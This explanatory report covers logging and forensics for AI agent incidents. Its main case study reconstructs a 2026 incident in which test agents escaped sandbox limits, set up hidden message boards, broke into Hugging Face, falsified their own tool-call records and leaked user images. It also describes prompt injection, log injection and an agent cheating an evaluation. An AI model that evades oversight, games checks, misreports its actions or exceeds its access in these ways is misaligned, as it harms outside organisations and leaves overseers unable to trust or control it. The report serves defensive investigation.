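# Keeping Evidence of AI Agent Failures Without Leaking It

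## What an agent run leaves behind, and why the record is itself a risk

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Companies use agents to write code, do research and serve customers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, cite a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them. When an agent that can move money or change files does harm, someone has to use records of the run to find out what text the model received, what it did and what led to the action. Those records hold customers' data and sometimes passwords, and they can contain text that an attacker wrote. Stopping the agent often destroys part of them.

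### One refund, step by step

An online shop uses an AI agent to answer support tickets. The agent has tools for looking up accounts, searching the shop's policy documents, issuing refunds and sending messages. A customer writes to ask where a parcel is, and the agent issues a refund of $84.20 that nobody asked for and the shop did not owe.

The run starts in the harness (sometimes called the scaffold), the software around the model that assembles its input, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. All the text the model receives at one step is called the context. At the first step, the context contains the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's ticket. The model can't access the shop's database directly. It can only write a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run a command, query or other action. Its first tool call is for the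 customer's account, and the harness runs the query and adds the result to the context. At the second step, the model calls for a search of the policy documents, which returns a page on late deliveries that the shop withdrew a month ago. At the third step, the model writes a few lines of reasoning, concluding that the parcel is late and late parcels earn a full refund, and then a tool call for the refund. The payment system issues the refund. At the fourth step, the model writes a polite message to the customer.

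A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, and it is often the most direct clue to a failure. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests. They also warn that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. In the refund case, the lines about late parcels may give the true cause, or they may be a plausible explanation for an action that something else caused, such as a sentence in the ticket.

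A transcript records the whole run in order, including inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, reasoning. A trace is a structured record of the same run, collected by monitoring software and divided into timed steps called spans. Many engineers use the two words interchangeably, but a trace can record every step without including any of the text.

Even a full transcript needs to be checked against what actually happened. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. Someone investigating the refund therefore also needs the payment system's records.

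### What the application log leaves out

Ordinary business software writes a line to an application log for each event. The tianpan.co blog post *Agent Incident Forensics* uses an invented refund case to show how little investigators can learn from such a line. The log records the amount, the time (14:23:09) and the name of the agent. The customer complains six days later. By then the company's staff have edited the agent's instructions four times, changed the model and rebuilt the search index, and the harness has trimmed the conversation history to fit a smaller context. The company can confirm that its agent issued the refund but cannot determine why.

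For the shop, the same log line could have at least five explanations. The policy search may have returned a withdrawn page, the account lookup may have returned another customer's order, the harness may have trimmed away an earlier message in which the customer declined a refund, or an employee may have introduced a mistake into the standing instructions. The ticket may also have contained a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in a model's input and that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Each fault needs a different repair, and the wrong repair leaves the fault in place. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a costlier case, in which a financial-advice agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The possible causes it lists include poisoned training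 data, a corrupted document store, a prompt injection, a model update and a weak check on the payment tool.

Rerunning the ticket can't establish what happened in the original run, because a model's output varies from run to run. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). If the shop reruns the ticket and sees no refund, it has learned little about the failed run. The rerun may also use a newer model and a corrected policy page.

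Monitoring software made for agents closes only part of this gap. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for such monitoring. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a trace identifies each operation and, preferably, the tool it used. The arguments and results of tool calls are optional extras that the operator must switch on, and so are the model's instructions, inputs and outputs. For the refund, the difference looks like this:

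| Question about the refund | Application log | Trace, default settings | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it includes times |
| How much was it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which tools ran before it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did the account lookup and policy search return? | No | No | Yes |
| What instructions and history did the model receive? | No | No | Yes, if the harness saved them as sent |
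| What reasoning did the model write? | No | No | Where the operator keeps it |

Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, likewise do not count a system as recording inputs and results if it keeps only identifiers, timestamps and status. They add that even detailed logs may be inadequate as evidence.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The victim did not have to click on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues tried to diagnose it from public advisories but could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised that it came from outside and followed it anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts,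 the outputs and the reasoning.

No single party is likely to hold all the evidence. If the shop rents its model from a provider, the shop has the logs, the instructions, the document store and the record of tool calls. The provider has the model's internals and its training data. A regulator who arrives later may have only the outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that what an investigator can conclude, and how confidently, depends more on this difference in access than on the type of AI system.

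### Three demands in conflict

The shop wants to keep enough evidence to explain a failure, prevent that evidence from becoming a new way for data to leak, and stop a misbehaving agent quickly. Each of these goals makes the other two harder to achieve.

Evidence and confidentiality conflict as soon as the shop switches on full recording. The account lookup returned the customer's name, address and order history, and the transcript now holds a copy. Only a handful of support staff might have access to the account database, while every engineer and an outside monitoring company might have access to the logging system. Partly for this reason, OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default and describes instructions, messages and outputs as sensitive. Some AI developers instead offer approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer normally stores no inputs or outputs, but Ezell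 and colleagues accept that this may make a thorough investigation impossible.

Stopping an agent immediately can destroy evidence, because the context of the current step may exist only in the harness's working memory, which is erased when the process ends. But if a shop's agent is issuing one wrong refund of $84.20 every minute, spending ten minutes copying that memory first costs the shop $842.

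Confidentiality can also delay stopping an agent. Suppose the shop masks account numbers in its live monitoring. The engineer on duty sees a run of refunds but cannot see that they all go to one account, and has to request access before deciding whether to halt the agent. Two cases in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) suggest that visibility matters. When an agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went beyond its task, staff monitoring the test system noticed unusual outgoing traffic and contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government portal on June 18, 2026, and the responsible agency received no notice until September 10, twelve weeks later. The cases differ in many ways besides monitoring, so they illustrate its value but cannot be used to measure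 it. Writing after these incidents and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, Goli calls a kill switch (any control that stops a running agent) necessary but insufficient, because the operator must also be able to reconstruct what happened.

Easing one conflict can worsen another. If the harness saves every context as it sends it, the engineer can stop the agent immediately and lose little evidence. But the shop then keeps a copy of all the customer data that passed through the agent, including data from the great majority of runs, in which nothing went wrong.

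### How a record can do harm or fail

The most familiar danger is that the wrong party reads the record. A single transcript may give an intruder, a curious employee or a supplier with broad access information they would otherwise have to collect from several systems. Investigators' notes are sensitive too. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current incident guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such notes can contain details of exploited weaknesses and of people who may have acted improperly.

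A record can also mislead the people entitled to read it. Suppose the ticket included the sentence "A supervisor has approved this refund." The transcript reproduces that sentence, and a hurried analyst may take it as true. If the analyst asks another language model to summarise the transcript, an instruction planted in the ticket may steer the summary. Placing text in a log to deceive or instruct the person or program that reads it is called log injection. The attacker needs no access to the log, because the harness copies the ticket into it.

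Finally, the shop may lose the record, or someone may alter it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a complaint in the sixth week could arrive after the record was deleted. An employee may correct the agent's instructions and save them under the old version name, as tianpan.co notes, overwriting the text that governed the refund. An agent with permission to write to its own log files could change or delete them.

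A defence against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. Encryption keeps strangers from reading a transcript, but it doesn't remove an instruction planted there. A tamper-evident log makes later changes to its entries detectable, but it can't show that an entry was false when the harness wrote it. Deleting records early reduces what a thief can take, though it also leaves investigators with less evidence.

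### Incident response and short-lived evidence

Incident response is the organised handling of a security failure. It starts with preparation, which for the shop means deciding in advance what to record and who may halt the agent. The shop then detects the incident by noticing the odd refunds, contains it, perhaps by withdrawing the refund tool, investigates the sequence of events and the root cause, and recovers by restoring normal service once the fault is fixed. The 2012 edition of the NIST guidance treated these steps as a self-contained cycle for a specialist team. In the edition that replaced it in April 2025, Nelson and colleagues make preparation part of an organisation's continuous risk management, group the other steps under Detect, Respond and Recover, and have lessons feed back at every point. They acknowledge that a thorough investigation can conflict with a quick return to normal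 operations, and ask responders to balance the two. They also count the data collected in an incident as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution.

Investigators conventionally collect the evidence that will vanish soonest first. The standard statement of this rule is *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), also known as RFC 3227. Its example order is the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the table of running processes, temporary files, the disk, remote logs, the physical layout of the network, and archival media. A disk will usually hold the same files an hour later, while memory changes constantly and disappears when the power goes, so an investigator who copies the disk first may lose the memory for no benefit. For the same reason, Brezinski and Killalea put collection ahead of analysis and advise against shutting a machine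 down before collection is complete.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the rule to AI systems. They list the model's internal calculations, data in transit over the network and the assembled context among the shortest-lived evidence, and note that operators rarely save any of it. They advise starting with the most volatile evidence within reach. The shop cannot reach the calculations inside a rented model, so it would start with the context in the harness's memory. Next come the harness's temporary files, then the policy documents and search index, which staff may update within days, then logs with a fixed retention period, and last the payment record.

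## Reconstructing a large agent incident: the July 2026 case

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to send each other messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its reconstruction of the incident in a technical report on August 26. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, published its own reconstruction, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out from the records what the agents had done and why.

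### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be closed off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server running Artifactory so that they could install software, and many of them shared one login. On May 12, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. Around May 26, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

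On June 26, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' traffic knocked out the server on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and switched to a fresh installation, which held none of the old messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

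ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken that way. Late on July 8, an agent with one of these impossible tasks started a new message board by writing messages as folder names on a fresh server. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On July 11, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the attack but did not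 know which model was behind it.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17. It was asking, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own infrastructure, partly with keys that earlier agents had left behind. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside hosting service. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies compared their records and confirmed that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

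### Three visits and three sets of data

METR and OpenAI agreed on the investigation on July 29. They planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators came back twice because each time they found the data could not support the conclusions they wanted to draw.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | A partial draft without confident conclusions |
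| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | Decoded files, estimated times and found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Matched messages to agents and worked out the order of events |

The way OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered as much as their number. It had assembled the 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities used. Such a search finds agents whose actions the investigators already know to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym transcripts of July 7 to 13 for the name of the server area that held the message board, followed by "zz", the two letters that began the agents' messages. This search didn't depend on whether an agent had attacked anyone, and it found 1,196 transcripts. Of these, 1,074 came from a research model that OpenAI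 never meant to release and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some of its safeguards off.

The investigators had misread some of the evidence when they had only the smaller set. The word PHASEONE appeared all over the board, and they took it for a stage in a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the board had handed its work to a successor with a larger budget, and the successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. On the third visit the investigators also discovered that some agents had falsified records of their own tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

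### From 1.2 million entries to messages with authors

On July 20, OpenAI copied the part of the package server that held the board, which contained about 20 million files and folders. METR worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz". The investigators examined samples of the remaining 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate messages, although most seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on their tests.

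Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. A folder name can hold only a little text, so an agent that wanted to share a file cut it into numbered fragments and made each one a folder name. METR's software grouped entries that shared a prefix, put them in numerical order, joined the text and tried to decode the result. It recovered 4,489 complete files and found 1,366 more that were damaged or incomplete. Together, these files account for 87% of the entries, averaging about 180 each. The investigators also identified about 63,000 ordinary messages. They estimate that the unclassified entries include a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages.

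An ordinary message was hard to understand on its own. The first one on the board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The sender's transcript shows that the agent had concluded that its target program discarded the output of the flawed code, so the specified flaw could never yield the flag, and it wanted suggestions. The investigators therefore traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. A model went through the transcripts, picked out the most important messages in each stretch, and noted what the agent was doing at the time. By matching messages one agent wrote to messages another read, METR could follow an idea across the board. For example, a technique for extracting data from Hugging Face appeared in one agent's transcript, a second agent reproduced it and posted the method, and hundreds of others dropped their work to join in.

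The reasoning in the transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct answer. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a scoring program to check their transcripts for the specified flaw. OpenAI did not run such a check. METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this imagined scorer worked. Someone with only the server logs would probably have concluded that the agents wanted the answers.

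The two reports differ on some points. OpenAI gives a broader motive, saying that agents inferred Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR says the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials on July 10 found two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. These differences remain unresolved because METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the agreed scope.

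### Testing for missing transcripts

A collection of transcripts doesn't show whether any are missing. METR could test for gaps because the board was on a different system. The investigators could pick messages from the board at random and check whether they had a transcript for each message's author.

They first ran this test in August on the set of 285. They drew 100 messages, judged from context that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and traced three of those to their authors. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six of the 15. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. This result led OpenAI to collect the larger set. Without the test, METR would have published an account based on less than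 a third of the evidence. Its draft would have mentioned the gap, but nobody could have known what the missing evidence contained.

In the final set, an AI agent tried to find out who wrote 100 new messages sent between July 7 and 13. It found the exact tool call behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, mostly in cases where the transcript broke off too early or a container reset had erased the relevant part. (METR's breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so it may count one message twice.) It could not trace the last message. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. With one untraced message in 100, the share from missing agents could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence, so "over 95%" would have been safer wording.

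The test measures only coverage of the board, but agents also communicated through other parts of the package server, external file-sharing services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages on the package server, and METR's searches suggest that the external channels carried only a small share. Both estimates cover only known channels. Agents could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it, since by July 19 they had the access needed to delete messages. METR saw several failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and considers serious tampering unlikely.

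There is much less evidence from before July 7. OpenAI gave METR one transcript from that period, from the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights. OpenAI assured the investigators that no critical steps were missing, but they could not test this.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Even the final set does not explain why. The investigators suspect some outside process killed them but do not know which. Records of when OpenAI's systems started and ended each run might have answered the question, which an agent's transcript cannot be expected to do.

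### Estimating when things happened

OpenAI's transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. Some runs lasted for days. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

METR estimated when each step occurred from the moments at which an agent happened to learn the time, because it had run a command that prints the date or received a web page with a fresh timestamp. It assumed that all steps between two such moments took equally long. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, the method places step 110 at 14:05. But if the agent spent the first nine of those minutes waiting for a download, step 110 occurred at about 14:09.

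To measure the error, METR hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to be close together, so this test understates the error in stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for these were within a few minutes.

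Errors of a few minutes do not affect the account of a three-day attack, but they matter when determining which of two agents had an idea first. METR's data dated one falsified tool record to before the message board existed. The investigators think this is a mistake, which could be in the transcript order, the estimated time or the classification. Storing a timestamp with each tool call would have made it unnecessary to estimate the times.

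### Models as log analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A person reading at normal speed would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed trees of further agents. OpenAI raised the limit on their use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave METR about $400,000 in free computing credits. The models' cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI provided a version without them.

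The main tool was the sweep, in which the model read every part of every transcript and looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. It wrote an explanation and a score from 1 to 5 for each passage it picked out. Another agent then read the highest-scoring passages, along with some random ones, and wrote up the results. METR ran 12 sweeps over the final set. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one sweep, and another found between three and six agents that briefly considered telling a human what was going on but didn't.

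The investigators checked samples by hand and found many errors. While preparing a figure, one analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for tampering found falsified tool records in 96 transcripts but missed the ones by the agent that founded the board. The share of agents counted as interested in altering their transcripts also depended heavily on the definition. It was at least 20% in the sweep, but about 50% under earlier, looser criteria.

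GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and labelled the change a harmless diagnostic. The analysis agent did not make the deception clear in its description of the episode. The investigators had a second analysis agent review that description, and it suggested that the first agent might have been too harsh, because the attacker had received approval from the message board.

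This bias matters more because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have been a better check, although OpenAI would have had to send its unredacted transcripts to a competitor or run the competitor's model itself.

METR believes that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human had enough time. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several sweeps, including those on team structures and joint projects, the investigators did not manage to read and use much of that analysis. The message counts and author tracing are the best-supported parts of the reconstruction, because OpenAI repeated some of that work and the investigators could check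 individual cases against the records. The descriptions of what agents intended depend much more on which passages the model selected and how it summarised them.

### Who set the terms

METR accepted the credits but took no payment for the investigation, and says that both decisions follow its standard policy. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR could outline the terms and state whether the removals mattered, and it says at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

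These terms give sceptics reasons to doubt the report. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and depended on the company to tell them which records existed. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign to the contrary, but that is weaker than having checked. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies it investigates. The investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

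On the questions it covers, the report is more credible than its terms might suggest. The investigators found that their data was incomplete, said so in their drafts and received four times as many transcripts as a result. The more serious limitation is the report's scope, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and its plans for repair. On June 27, within the agreed period, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the package server as a message board and let the run continue. That was perhaps the best opportunity to prevent the attack, but METR's chronology omits this decision, skipping from June 26 to the outage of July 4. The public knows about it because OpenAI chose to report it. OpenAI acknowledges that early signals could have prompted a faster response and says it is reviewing its procedures separately. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue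 AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published the same day as both reports, covered the findings and what the company had still not disclosed.

That summer, Anthropic investigated four cases in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it reported the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment. Conclusions about what a model believed was real depend even more on interpretation than METR's account of motives, and Anthropic was interpreting the behavior of its own models.

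The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, was testing models built by another organisation, OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the institute's staff had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. An alarm that goes off at any outside connection would be useless in such a test, so someone has to recognise which connections are out of place. The institute still contained its incident within an hour, while at OpenAI eight days passed between the agents' first commands on Hugging Face's servers and the alert that led to their discovery.

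### What later reviews of the logs found

The METR investigation covered one message board over a few days. In September, outsiders began to find traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

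Reports of more sites followed within days. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) cites six independent investigations that together found more than ten further websites. Fortune (2026) describes a chemistry wiki, built by a high-school teacher, that agents edited nearly 30 times between May and July, and text-sharing sites where they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers behind the wiki report, told Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman that the group had credible evidence from 23 previously unreported sites and that nobody knew how much more there was.

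These researchers had no access to OpenAI's transcripts. They worked from edit histories and public usage statistics, which OpenAI did not control and which had recorded the agents' activity as a side effect. Such records can show that agents were active on a site and what they wrote there. An investigator still needs the operator's logs to learn which run an agent belonged to and what task it was pursuing.

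On September 25, OpenAI announced a more serious finding from its own review. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and that the company declined to say when this happened or whether the images showed real people. The agents had uploaded training and evaluation data from OpenAI's research systems to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. According to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI wrote on its incident page that most of the images were offline by then and that it was still trying to have the others removed.

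The reports differ on how far the users had agreed to this use of their images. Geo News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) that they had authorised OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Many people who never change a default setting would object to being told they had authorised this, even though they had not opted out. OpenAI also said that it had run the images through a privacy filter and could no longer link them to individual users. This gives the users some protection, but presumably also prevents the company from telling them what happened.

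OpenAI stated in its August report that the activity it described had no impact on customer data. That statement concerned the Hugging Face incident, and the images came to light in the wider review of what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere. Mills reports that OpenAI at first treated the July attack mainly as a security breach, and only later as part of a pattern of agents using illegitimate means to complete difficult tasks. This change widened the search beyond the intruder's path through the affected systems, which a breach investigation would follow, because the pattern could show up in any run, including runs that triggered no alert.

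By mid-September, OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents, according to a person briefed on the review. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that by the start of October the company had notified more than 100 organisations and was working through about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI expects the work to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has conceded that the company was slower than it would have liked, citing the volume of data it has to assess.

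## Deciding what to record

Many of the July 2026 transcripts ran to millions of tokens but had no timestamps for individual actions, which an investigation may need. Wang and colleagues argue that whether a log contains enough evidence depends on the question, not the size of the log, and that nobody can faithfully recover what the logging software left out during the run. An operator therefore has to decide what to record by starting from the questions an investigator will ask.

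### Five questions and the evidence they need

For the support agent that issued an unwanted refund of $84.20, the questions look like this:

| Question | Least evidence that answers it | Sensitive data in that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Every tool call in order, with its arguments, time and success or failure, plus the payment system's own record | Order numbers, amounts and addresses, and sometimes passwords that an agent typed into a command |
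| What did the model see? | The exact context at the step that produced the refund, with a label for the origin of each part | Everything the customer wrote and the tools returned, the shop's private instructions, and any text an attacker planted |
| Where did the figure of $84.20 come from? | The earlier inputs and tool results, each with a fixed identifier, and a table linking the agent's citations to those identifiers | The contents of the inputs and results (the table itself holds only identifiers) |
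| On whose authority did the agent act? | The person behind the request, the account the agent used, its permissions at that moment and any approval | Names of customers and staff, and a map of who may do what |
| Would it happen again? | The model version, settings, instructions, tools and documents as they stood, and the results of repeated trials | Trade secrets and a working copy of the customer's data |

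Finding out what the model saw exposes the most data, because the context contains material from every system the agent has consulted. Finding out on what authority the agent acted requires much less data, but operators can easily fail to collect it. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, the company's toolkit for building agents, the Agent SDK, by default labels each event with the credential that the service uses to call Anthropic. If the shop serves all its customers through one credential, every refund carries the same identity, so the shop has to attach the customer's identifier to each run itself. It should also save the limits in force at the time, such as a $100 maximum for refunds without approval, since an employee may change them before anyone investigates.

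### Where, what and how to log

Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to agent logging by ten criteria that an operator can also use as a checklist. Three concern where the software records: across the whole run, at each call to a model or tool, and at each exchange between agents or separate systems. Five concern what it keeps: the identity and state of the agents, inputs and results, measurements such as times and costs, reasoning, and permissions. The last two concern how it captures the data: from inside the harness, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary such as a payment gateway.

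Most of the approaches record individual calls well but links between agents less consistently. Suppose the support agent hands a case to a separate billing agent. Each agent's log may be complete, but unless both logs save an identifier for the message between them, an investigator has to guess which request led to which refund. Reasoning and permissions are also often missing, because a harness can capture a tool call as it passes, but someone has to arrange for the other two to be logged.

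Software inside the harness has access to the agent's context, but it records only what the harness handles. If the agent runs a script that contacts the payment system directly, the request reaches the gateway but may not pass through the harness. The gateway, however, has no record of the ticket or the step that led to the request. Few of the approaches combine the two sets of records, which requires an identifier that appears in both. Anthropic's toolkit can pass an identifier for the current trace to the shell commands its agents run, so that programs started by those commands can include it in their own records.

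### Three levels of recording

If the shop recorded only actions, its record of the refund run would contain an account lookup, a policy search, a refund and a message, each with its time and arguments. An investigator could tell that the agent searched the policies before issuing the refund, and that it issued the refund only once. But these actions are consistent with all five possible causes of the refund, from a withdrawn policy page to a trimmed conversation history.

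If the shop also keeps full inputs and outputs, the record includes the ticket, the result of each tool call and the text the model wrote. An investigator could then find the withdrawn page, the wrong order or the planted instruction by reading the record. Trimming would still be hard to detect. If the harness cut the customer's earlier message declining a refund before the model's next step, the message would remain in the record, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

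Saving a complete snapshot at each decision avoids this mistake. The snapshot contains the context exactly as the harness sent it, the model version and settings, the tool descriptions, and the versions of the policy documents and search index. An investigator can use it to distinguish all five causes. The disadvantage is that each context repeats most of the previous one. If the first context is 3,000 words long and each step adds 500, the contexts in a run of n steps total 3,000n + 250n(n − 1) words. For 100 steps that is about 2.8 million words, with only about 53,000 words of distinct text. The shop can avoid most of this repetition by saving each piece of text once and recording, for every step, an ordered list of the pieces in the context.

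That saves storage but leaves the privacy risk unchanged, so the shop should match the level of recording to the damage a tool can do. Parcel lookups need little more than a list of actions on record. Refunds move money and lead to disputes, so the harness could take snapshots throughout each run and discard them at the end if the agent never called the refund tool. Wang and colleagues suggest recording in more detail once something looks suspicious. This would help with a long attack, but a mistaken refund may look ordinary until the customer complains days later.

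Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of runs to save money. If the shop keeps 10%, there is a 90% chance it has no record of the disputed refund. OpenTelemetry recommends that software that uploads message content to separate storage do so for every run, including those the sampling would drop.

### Correct answers without support in the log

Even full inputs and outputs may not show where a value came from. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents that handled payments at a simulated bank. They had asked each agent to write a short explanation before every tool call and to cite the inputs it relied on by labels such as "in-3". From 96 runs, they obtained 64 cases in which an action used a value they could check mechanically, such as the account number in a transfer.

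In one case, the agent read a bill containing an account number, transferred money to that account and cited in-3. Anyone can see from the log that the number appeared in the bill. But nothing in the tool log identifies in-3 as the bill, because that link exists only in a table matching the labels to records. The researchers gave two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each case with and without the table, and asked which of the earlier records containing the value the agent had cited. In 28 of the 64 cases, the only justified answer without the table is that the evidence is insufficient. The models' answers in those 28 cases were:

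| Model and evidence | Supported finding | Correctly declined | Unsupported finding | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no table | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, no table | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

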